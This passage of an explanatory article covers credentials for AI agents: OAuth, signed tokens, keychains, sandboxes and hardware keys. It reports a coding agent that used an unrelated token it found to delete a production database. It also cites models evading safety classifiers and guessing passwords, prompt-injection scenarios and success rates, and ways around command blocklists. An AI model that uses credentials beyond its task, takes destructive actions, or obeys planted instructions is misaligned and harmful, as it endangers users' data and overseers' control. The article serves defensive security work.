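# Identity and Credentials for AI Agents: Keychains, Session Tokens and Recognition Across Platforms

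## Credentials, tokens and principals

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools until a task ends. The tools may read a mailbox, edit a program or place an order, and most of them connect to a service that requires proof of who is asking and what they may do. Identity and credentials for AI agents is the branch of computer security that covers what proof an agent presents, who issued it, how much it permits and what record it leaves. Most of the methods are older than agents. Web services have long used them to let one program act on a person's account in another, and standards bodies are now working out how far they apply to agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a consultation on this question with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and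 Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

A principal is a person, organisation or piece of software to which a system attributes actions and grants permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats survey figures according to which 45.6% of organisations still run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as a principal in its own right. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

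Suppose Ana, a software developer, asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug in one repository, where her team keeps a program's code and its history. She also asks it to open a pull request, a proposal that her colleagues review before the change goes in. The agent needs permission to read that repository, upload changed code and file the proposal. But the laptop also holds the keys to her company's cloud account, a login for her mail, and a token for publishing new versions of a software package that other people install. The agent needs none of these to fix the bug, but whether it could use them depends on where they are stored and what form they take.

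### Who is asking, and what may they do?

When Ana collects a parcel at the post office, she first gives her name (identification). The clerk then compares her face with her passport (authentication) and checks that the parcel is addressed to her (authorization). Each step can fail while the others succeed. For example, if Ana asks for her neighbour's parcel, her passport still proves who she is, but she isn't entitled to the parcel.

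Online services follow the same steps using credentials, which are data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Some credentials combine these steps. If the post office hands a parcel to whoever brings the collection slip, the slip is enough to authorize the collection without anyone checking who that person is. Many of the credentials on Ana's laptop work like the slip.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

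A password is a secret that a person shares with a service, and it normally opens the whole account. Web applications that needed a user's data from another service used to ask for the user's password to that service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed the password and all the data it protected. Hardt was describing web applications, but the same problems apply to an agent that holds its user's login.

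An API key is a long string that a service issues for programs to use. It keeps the password out of the program, and the owner can usually cancel one key without affecting the rest. But Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they work for anyone with a copy, don't identify who is using them, tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no standing as a standard, written by engineers from six companies, including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division.

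A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy of it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies how a program sends one, by putting the word "Bearer" and the token into a header of its web request. The alternative is proof of possession, where the sender must also show control of a private key tied to the token, so a thief cannot use a copy of the token without the key.

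Tokens also differ in what the string contains. Some are meaningless references that the service looks up with the issuer. Others contain the permissions themselves and a digital signature, which the issuer computes from the text with a private key and others can check with the matching public key. Altering a signed token invalidates the signature, but the token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it unless the service requires something more.

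### Inside a signed token

The usual format comes from Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), *JSON Web Token (JWT)*. A signed token in this format is three runs of encoded text with full stops between them: a header that names the signing method, a set of "claims", and the signature. The encoding hides nothing, and anyone who holds the token can reverse it. For Ana's task the claims might decode to this (the values are invented):

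```
{
  "iss": "login.codehost.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.codehost.example",
  "client_id": "coding-agent",
  "scope": "code:read code:write pull-request:create",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "jti": "7f3c91d2"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the system that made the token. The subject (`sub`) is the principal the token is about, here Ana's account. The audience (`aud`) is the service the token is valid for. The scope is the set of operations and resources the token permits, in words the issuer chooses. This scope does not limit the agent to one repository. The expiry (`exp`), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 11:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, one hour after the time of issue (`iat`). The remaining fields hold the name of the program that obtained the token and a serial number.

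The 2015 standard makes all the claims it defines optional and does not define a scope claim. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* makes every field above except the scope compulsory in tokens that grant access to services, and says the scope should appear whenever the program asked for one. The service must reject a token if the issuer is not the one it expects, if the service's own name is missing from the audience, if the signature does not match the issuer's keys, or if the token has expired.

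Without the audience check, someone who obtained Ana's code-hosting token could try it at any other service that trusts the same issuer. The earlier the expiry date the issuer sets, the less time a stolen copy stays useful. The sample token in Bertocci's text is valid for about 245 days.

### An OAuth login, step by step

OAuth is the widely deployed answer to the password problem that Hardt described. It involves four parties. Ana is the user. The client is the program that wants access, here the coding agent. The service holds the repository. Between them stands the authorization server, which decides whether to issue an access token and with what limits. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, for use at a service. In the commonest form of login, the authorization-code flow, the steps are these:

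1. The agent opens a page of the authorization server in Ana's browser. The request includes the agent's client identifier, the scope it wants, a return address and a random value called the state.
2. Ana logs in on that page and approves or refuses the request. Her password goes to the authorization server and nowhere else.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code and the same state value. If the state does not match, the agent discards the reply, since it may come from a login that somebody else started.
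4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorization server, outside the browser. If it has credentials of its own, it authenticates with them here.
5. The authorization server checks that the code is valid, that it issued the code to this client and that the return address is unchanged. It replies with an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The agent attaches the access token to its requests. The service checks the token each time and, if all is well, does what the request asks.

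Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might see it. The code passes through the browser, so Hardt limits it to one use and says it should expire within ten minutes. If someone tries to use the code again, the authorization server must refuse the request and should cancel any tokens already issued for that code.

In Hardt's sample reply, the access token lasts an hour. After that, the service returns an "invalid token" error, and the agent exchanges its refresh token at the authorization server for a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The agent never sends the refresh token to the service. A stolen refresh token is still more useful to a thief than a stolen access token, because it lasts longer and can be used to get new access tokens, unless the authorization server also requires the client to authenticate. Refreshing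 does not help if the agent attempts something outside its scope. The service then returns an "insufficient scope" error, and Ana would normally have to approve a wider scope.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) would replace both 2012 standards, but it was still a draft in October 2026. It keeps the flow described above. According to *OAuth 2.1*, a guide from the vendor Curity, the revision drops two older options, one in which the client collects the user's password itself and one that delivers the access token through the browser.

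### What an agent is made of

Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, gathers the context: Ana's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever has happened so far. It sends this to the language model, which returns text naming a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, until the model's output or a rule in the harness ends the run. To fix Ana's bug, the agent might read the bug report, search the code, edit a file, run the tests, edit again after they fail, then upload the change and open the pull request.

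"The agent" can therefore mean several things that a service might need to distinguish. The model is a set of trained weights, often hosted by a vendor and shared by many customers. The harness is the program on Ana's laptop that makes the calls. A session is one bounded run on a task, from her request to the finished pull request. Ana is the person served. The code host learns very little from knowing which model produced a request, since a stranger's agent may run on the same model. Otsuka and colleagues draw similar distinctions and point out that one configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Telling those processes apart requires a workload identity, which is issued to running software based on verified facts about where and how it runs.

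The split between model and harness also matters for handling secrets. The model only returns text, so it doesn't need to see credentials, and Kasselman and colleagues' draft forbids it from accessing them.

A script that downloads the repository every night, runs the tests and mails Ana the result makes only the calls its author fixed in advance, so an administrator can read it and grant exactly the permissions it needs. An agent chooses which services to call at run time, and it may make different calls for the same request on different days. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how anyone can establish "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at the outset. The harness sets some bounds, because the model can use only the tools the harness offers. But coding agents commonly get a command line, which can start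 almost any program on the laptop.

The other difference is that the nightly script treats a bug report as inert data, while the model receives the report in the same stream of text as Ana's instructions. An outsider may therefore redirect the agent by planting a sentence in the report, an attack known as prompt injection.

Proposals differ on how many new mechanisms this requires. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more kind of running software and assemble their framework mostly from existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents designed from first principles, arguing that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do next. The same is true of an employee's badge, and organisations manage that risk by limiting which doors the badge opens. The two groups disagree less about a case as simple as Ana's, because Otsuka and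 colleagues accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. Their objection applies once agents pass work to further agents.

### Acting for Ana, or as Ana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, one principal acts for another while remaining separately identified. In impersonation, it acts with the other principal's credential, so the service sees only that other principal. If Ana sends her neighbour to the post office, he is acting by delegation when he shows his own passport and a signed note from her, and by impersonation when he presents her passport as his own.

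A token that makes the agent indistinguishable from Ana may still allow only one operation and expire in a minute, but the service can't tell which of them acted. The example token has Ana in its subject field and the coding agent in its client field, so a code host that records both can later separate the agent's changes from hers. A host that records only the subject will show Ana uploading the code herself. If the agent uses the login already stored on her laptop, the host has no second name to record, and the agent can do whatever that login allows.

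## How a credential in an agent's reach causes harm

Once an agent runs on Ana's laptop, a login stored there can harm her in several ways. The agent may find the login and use it to get past an obstacle in a job she assigned. An outsider may plant text that steers the agent into using or publishing it. Or a thief may take it without the agent's help, through malicious software on the laptop or a break-in at a company that holds one of her tokens. If the only token within reach covered a single repository, her cloud account would be safe in all of these cases. Tying the token to a private key mostly helps against the thief.

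### How much is within reach

People commonly give agents their own logins, and keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*. Two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards institute, wrote the post, drawing on responses to its consultation.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites two counts that indicate the scale of the problem. The first covers 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to agents. 88% of them need credentials, 53% rely on fixed API keys or on access tokens that a person creates by hand, and only 8.5% use OAuth. The second, a survey of public code on GitHub, found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, and 2,117 of them (about 9%) were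 valid.

Both figures are second-hand and describe published code, which may be tidier or messier than companies' private code. But they are based on counts of actual files, while the figures on shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues repeat come from survey responses.

### An agent uses what it finds: PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, wrote about it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on the central facts but disagree about whose failure made the deletion possible.

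By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage behind a database. It needed a Railway token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the production data, with a single request to Railway's API. Crane says this took nine seconds.

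The token on the PocketOS machine was meant for web addresses, but it could delete a database because it had account scope, the widest Railway offered. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that nothing warned him of this when he created the token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Railway offered them for one workspace, one project or a single environment within a project, and it also offered OAuth for outside applications. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

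Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limited in where they work, but he mentions fine-grained permissions only for OAuth. A token confined to staging could not have touched the production volume. But a token for managing web addresses in the production project might still have been able to delete that project's data. Crane's complaint that he could not limit a token to certain operations is therefore partly justified, even if "root" overstates it.

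The backups also seemed to be lost. Crane writes that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

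Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. He explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening, but also that a three-month gap remains. The article may have taken the gap from Crane's account, which he wrote before the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that the data was recovered.

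A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The API had no such delay. Railway has since added one. In August 2026, its support bot told a customer in the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody could shorten it.

The Deep Dive found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The only account of Cursor's side comes from Crane, who quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands that would damage production systems.

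Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked it why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it said it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that only staging would be affected. This is weak evidence of what happened. A language model asked such a question writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, and a question that presumes fault makes an admission more likely. The rule it cites also doesn't fit, because it forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The request and the scope of the token are much better evidence, and neither side disputes them.

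Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, gives some idea of how often agents do this. When the company monitored its own internal use, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and rarer cases where the model tried to get into a service illegitimately. In one of these, an early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. The behaviour is rare, but it can happen without an attacker when an agent meets an obstacle that a credential would remove.

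In the PocketOS case, Railway would have refused the deletion if the token's scope had been limited to changing web addresses. An audience check would not have helped, because the agent used the token at the service that issued it. Proof of possession would have helped only if the private key had been kept where the agent could not use it.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs on Ana's laptop generally run with ambient authority, which means her permissions apply to whatever a program does because it runs under her account. The program never has to specify which permission it is using. When the coding agent runs a command, that command can use her cloud keys as easily as her login for the code host.

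The danger is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

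Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acts for others, and a confused one because it has authority from two sources and cannot keep them separate. It wrote the statistics on Tymshare's authority and should have written the debugging output on the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each file.

The obvious repairs did not solve the problem. Nobody could list every file the compiler should refuse, since new ones kept appearing and some users had good reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. By the end, the rule that decided whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

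Hardy's proposed remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, even if they knew the file's name.

### Ana's agent reads a hostile bug report

Suppose Ana's repository is public, so anyone can file an issue, the code host's term for a bug report or request. A stranger files one that describes a real fault. In the last paragraph, the stranger tells any coding agent to copy the developer's cloud settings into the pull request so that the problem can be reproduced. Those settings include Ana's cloud keys, which her agent can read and the stranger can't. If the agent follows the instruction, the keys end up in a pull request that anyone can read, and the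 code host has only received a valid request from Ana's account.

This is the compiler's mistake again, since the agent uses Ana's authority to act on a stranger's words. It is worse here because the compiler's user could choose only a file name, while a stranger can use the text of an issue to suggest any action. The stranger needs a place to put text that the agent will read and a useful permission within the agent's reach. To steal a key, he also needs a way for the agent to send it out.

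A capability in Hardy's sense would help here. If the harness held only a token for this repository, the agent could not open the cloud account even if it followed the hostile paragraph's instructions. But the agent must still be able to change code in the repository, so planted text might get it to hide a backdoor in the bug fix. Limiting the credential can't prevent this, because the fix and the backdoor require the same access, so it matters that Ana's colleagues review the pull request.

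Proof of possession would protect a token that the agent publishes, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a harmful request, because that request would carry valid proof.

An agent can also leak secrets without reading any hostile text. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes tests in which a user innocently asks how a project is configured, and the agent reads the configuration files and prints the credentials in its reply. In another test, the agent has read credentials for an earlier job, and when the user later asks for a document giving a database's address, the agent includes the live passwords. The hostile versions look almost as harmless. They ask for a "drift report" comparing current settings with earlier ones, and some get the agent to schedule the report so that credentials keep leaking after the conversation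 ends.

A secret that has entered the conversation is hard to take back. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) traces how one appearance in a prompt, a file or a tool's settings produces several lasting copies before the agent has made any API request. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that tools that scan repositories for secrets may miss leaks through temporary output, and that no benchmark yet measures such leaks under realistic development conditions. The published measurements instead cover how often an agent follows planted instructions.

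### How often planted instructions work

The largest public test of 2026 was a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each participant wrote text for one spot in a prepared scenario, such as a comment in a code repository or the body of an email. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, much like Ana's, a developer asks for a bug fix and the participant's text is meant to make the agent add a backdoor.

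Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was lower in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in others. Even against the most resistant model, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to target. A stranger writing to Ana's repository would have neither advantage. Developers have since replaced the models in the test.

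Most figures for newer models come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and several rivals on attacks from a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system to expose its weaknesses. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | With 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
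| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that gives about 38% within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured figure. The measured figure is probably lower because attempts succeed repeatedly in some situations and fail in others. An average over all situations then understates the risk in the vulnerable ones, and an attacker who can experiment will look for those.

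Anthropic's coding test supports the same conclusion. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, it succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but these were spread over 13 scenarios. This was a large improvement on Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts and 23 scenarios. An extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the Opus 5 figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards.

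OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar advance. In the company's own test of planted instructions, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI trained and tested the model with the same family of automated attacker, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

Attack success rates from different tests shouldn't be compared directly. The rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition but 4.7% for one attempt in another Gray Swan benchmark, which used especially strong attacks. The rate in that benchmark reached 63% at 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

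The trend is clearly downward, and a stranger who files one bug report has little chance of manipulating a current model. But he can file the same report in many places. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.2% follow its instructions, 20 agents will act for him, and what he gains depends on the credentials they can reach.

### Theft without the agent's help

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began with an AI tool, though no agent misbehaved. The tool's maker, Context.ai, had launched an office suite in June 2025 whose agents could act in a user's other applications, and it held users' OAuth tokens to make this possible. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let individual employees do so.

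Trend Micro, a security company, traces the theft of Context.ai users' tokens to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems, called in investigators and shut those systems down. It concluded only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and document system.

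According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use one to pass it an API key. The stolen variables were those that customers had not marked as sensitive, which Vercel stored in a form it could turn back into readable text. Because unmarked variables could still contain secrets, Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens or database passwords among them as exposed and replace them.

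One stolen token exposed the credentials of companies that may never have heard of Context.ai. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK notes that the attacker needed neither a password nor a second login factor, because the token was valid and the attacker used it within its permissions. The commentator compares this with a case from late 2025, in which attackers stole OAuth tokens from the integration provider Salesloft-Drift and used them to enter hundreds of its customers' systems.

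The attack on Vercel depended on a bearer token that gave access to far more than the office suite could have needed. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attacker could reach. Requiring proof of possession would have made the token useless to him, as long as Context.ai kept the private key out of his reach. Cancelling every user's token in March might also have cut the attack short, depending on when he first used the token.

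Thieves also steal credentials directly from developers' machines, and agents have given them a new way to do it. Many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users download to teach an agent a task. A malicious skill can run its scripts with whatever access the agent has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign known as ClawHavoc that used this method to collect API keys, keys for logging in to remote computers, passwords saved in browsers and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. In July 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs reported another campaign, which targeted credentials typical of software developers, including cloud tokens and logins for the registries where they publish packages, both of which Ana has on her laptop.

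This kind of theft only requires the attacker to get one program running under Ana's account. Proof of possession gives little protection if the private key is in a file next to the token, because the program can copy both. Where the secrets are stored also affects whether anyone notices the theft. A program that opens a credential file may leave a trace in the file system, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns that reading environment variables leaves none there, and those variables often hold the keys to several services.

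## What a host keychain protects, and from whom

A host keychain is the operating system's encrypted store for passwords, keys and tokens. If Ana moved her credentials there from configuration files and environment variables, they would be safer from someone who steals her laptop or logs in to it under another account. Her own agent might still be able to read them, depending on how the operating system decides which programs may read an item. macOS, Windows and Linux do this differently.

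### How the three stores work

macOS has two keychains, and Apple's *TN3137*, a note for developers, sets out the differences. The older one is a file. According to Apple's *Login keychain*, macOS unlocks it when the user logs in, and its password is by default the login password. Each item has an access control list, which pairs operations, such as signing with a key, with the programs trusted to perform them. Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes the check. If no entry covers the operation, macOS refuses. If an entry covers it and names the program, macOS grants access silently. For any other program it asks Ana, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow. Always Allow adds the program to the list, so she won't see the question again.

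The newer keychain came from the iPhone. macOS uses a program's entitlements, which are permissions attached to its code signature, to decide what it can read there, and only programs from the same developer can share items. Decrypting a secret always involves the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, according to Apple's *Keychain data protection*. Developers can also require a fingerprint or password before macOS releases an item. But a program must be packaged as a full app to carry these entitlements, and command-line tools normally aren't, so they tend to use the older keychain.

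Docker's *Manage credentials*, a guide to running agents in isolation, names the equivalents on other systems. Windows has the Credential Manager. Linux desktops have keyrings such as GNOME Keyring and KDE Wallet, which programs reach through a common interface called the Secret Service. Windows encrypts saved credentials with keys that depend on the user's login, so another account can't decrypt them. But an ordinary desktop program running as Ana can retrieve, without a prompt, the entries that developer tools save there. GNOME Keyring is similar. Logging in normally unlocks it, and then any program that can reach D-Bus, the message channel between desktop programs, can request any item.

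Some Linux machines, especially servers, have no keyring running. On these machines, Docker's tool saves secrets in a file protected only by file permissions, and prints a notice that it has done so.

All three stores protect against a stolen disk and against other users of the same computer. If the laptop is switched off, full-disk encryption already protects the secrets on a stolen disk, even those in plain files. Only macOS seriously tries to keep one of Ana's programs away from another's secrets. Docker recommends a keychain over its fallback file because a keychain controls access for each application, but this reason overstates what Credential Manager and GNOME Keyring do.

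### Asking a program that already has permission

Suppose Ana's code host is GitHub, and she has logged in with its command-line tool, `gh`, which saved her token in the keychain. GitHub's *gh auth token* documents a command that prints this token. An agent with a command line can run it, which puts the token in the model's context. The keychain has worked as designed, because it released the token to a program that was allowed to read it, without checking who started that program.

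The agent can do damage without seeing the token. It can tell `gh` to open a pull request or, if the token permits, delete a repository, and `gh` will fetch the token and send the request. This makes `gh` a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Ana could give the agent a list of forbidden commands, but such lists are hard to get right. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on confining agents. One of them presents ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to generate ways around such a list and a sandbox to test whether they work. In tests on 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

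Some tools save their secrets in a way that weakens the macOS check further. Zalando's *go-keyring*, a library for command-line tools, works on macOS by calling `security`, Apple's general-purpose keychain tool. macOS then records `security` as the program trusted to read the item, and any program can run `security`. Developers have a reason to accept this because it avoids repeated password prompts. When they rebuild a program, macOS may no longer recognise it as the one on the list, but `security` stays the same.

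In July 2026, the security company Silverfort reported in *Skipping the lock* that any program running under the user's account could silently read the saved login of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. The login included a long-lived refresh token and the tokens for any connected MCP servers. Anthropic's desktop app stores its tokens in an encrypted file and keeps only the encryption key in the keychain, tied to the app's signature. When Silverfort tried the same kind of read on the desktop app, macOS asked for the password.

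On Windows and Linux, Claude Code keeps its login in an ordinary file. Silverfort sees one advantage in that, since security software can watch for programs that open the file.

Anthropic closed Silverfort's report in 19 minutes. By Silverfort's account, the company replied that processes running as the same user are already fully trusted, so separating them adds no meaningful boundary. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) explains the reasoning, which is that hostile code could wait until the token is used or record the password as the user types it. But the article adds that a prompt would stop malware that runs once and takes what it can, and that Anthropic later said tighter access rules were worth making.

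Anthropic's argument is sound for malware that can wait, but less convincing for agents. Ana's coding agent is a process running as her, and a stranger can try to steer it with a bug report. The agent usually couldn't answer a password prompt, and the prompt would alert her. Prompts protect her only if they are rare. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

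### Other places where secrets sit

Ana's laptop also holds credentials outside the keychain. An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI, that holds private keys for logging in to remote computers and code hosts, and signs with them on request. A login cookie is a token that a website stores in the browser to recognise the user's later requests. The table assumes that an AI agent runs under Ana's account with a command line and no sandbox.

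| Where the secret is | Encrypted at rest | Readable by the agent | Copyable | Usable without being copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host keychain | Yes | Often, through an approved tool; on macOS, sometimes only after a prompt | Yes, once read | Yes, through a tool such as `gh` |
| Environment variable | No; it sits in memory, and often in a plain startup file too | Yes, if the agent inherits it | Yes | Yes, by programs the agent starts |
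| Configuration file | Usually only by full-disk encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes, by tools that read the file themselves |
| SSH agent | Depends on whether the original key file has a passphrase | No, though the key file may be | Not through the SSH agent | Yes, by requesting signatures |
| Browser cookies | Depends on the browser | Often, though it may need a key from the keychain | Yes | Yes, if the agent can control the browser |

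Copying credentials matters most when the thief has only brief access to the machine. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malware also ran AI command-line tools it found on the machines to help search for secrets.

### Moving the agent behind a wall

All three stores keep each user's secrets separate, so Ana can run the agent under its own user account, where it can't access her keychain or private files. She has to share the repository folder with that account and give the agent its own credential for the code host. A container offers similar protection by giving the agent its own view of the file system, which doesn't include her credential files unless she shares the folders that hold them.

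An agent in an operating-system sandbox still runs under Ana's account, but the system blocks particular actions. *Local Agent Proxy*, Infisical's documentation for a secret-management product, describes a sandbox in which the agent can read most of the disk, but not the keychain or the usual credential folders for cloud services, SSH, package registries and GitHub. The agent can't write to those folders either, because an agent started in Ana's home folder could otherwise add a stranger's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to her laptop. The product also removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD.

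Blocking the files achieves little if a helper program outside the sandbox still accepts requests from inside it. A process that can reach the SSH agent's socket, its local connection point, can log in as Ana without opening a key file. Infisical therefore withholds the addresses of that socket and of D-Bus, through which programs can reach the Linux keyring. Docker instead forwards Ana's SSH agent into the sandbox so that the AI agent can upload code and sign its changes. Her private key stays outside, but the AI agent can use it for as long as the sandbox runs, subject to Docker's limits on network connections.

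Rules based on names and places also miss some secrets. A variable called DATABASE_URL often contains a password, but its name matches none of the words on Infisical's list. A token in an ordinary project file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, stays readable too. The agent can also edit the project, so it could add a command to a build script. If Ana later runs that script outside the sandbox, the command runs with her permissions and can call her keychain tools.

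Users may also weaken the sandbox to get work done. `gh` may refuse to start if the sandbox blocks its settings folder, and the obvious fix is to let the agent read the settings file. Infisical warns that this file may contain the GitHub token itself, and suggests pointing `gh` at an empty folder instead. On Windows, the product has no sandbox and won't start unless the user turns sandboxing off, which leaves the keyring and credential files exposed.

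The isolation between a container and its host can have flaws. Rashidi lists a flaw, since patched, in the widely used container software runc that let a specially built container reach the host's files. He also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in container setups.

### Keys that stay in hardware

A security chip can create a private key and never release it. On Macs this chip is called the Secure Enclave, and on most Windows PCs it is called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A program sends the chip some data and gets back a signature. Malware can't copy the key off the laptop, so it can use the key only while it has access to the laptop. During that time, any process allowed to request signatures can log in as Ana.

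Hardware can't protect a bearer token in this way. The program has to send the service the whole token, so the token leaves the chip's protection every time it is used. For hardware to protect the credential, the service must accept signatures instead, as SSH servers do, or tokens tied to a key.

Apple lets developers require a fingerprint or password each time a program uses a key. That would prevent silent misuse, but Ana would have to touch the sensor whenever the agent uploaded code, so she could not leave the agent to work alone.

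### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator*, a paper dated November 2026 by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, tries to keep the benefits of hardware keys without requiring a touch for every request. Its model is the passkey, a login method that gives each website its own key pair and relies on the browser, rather than the user, to determine which site a key works on. For Ana, the design would work like this:

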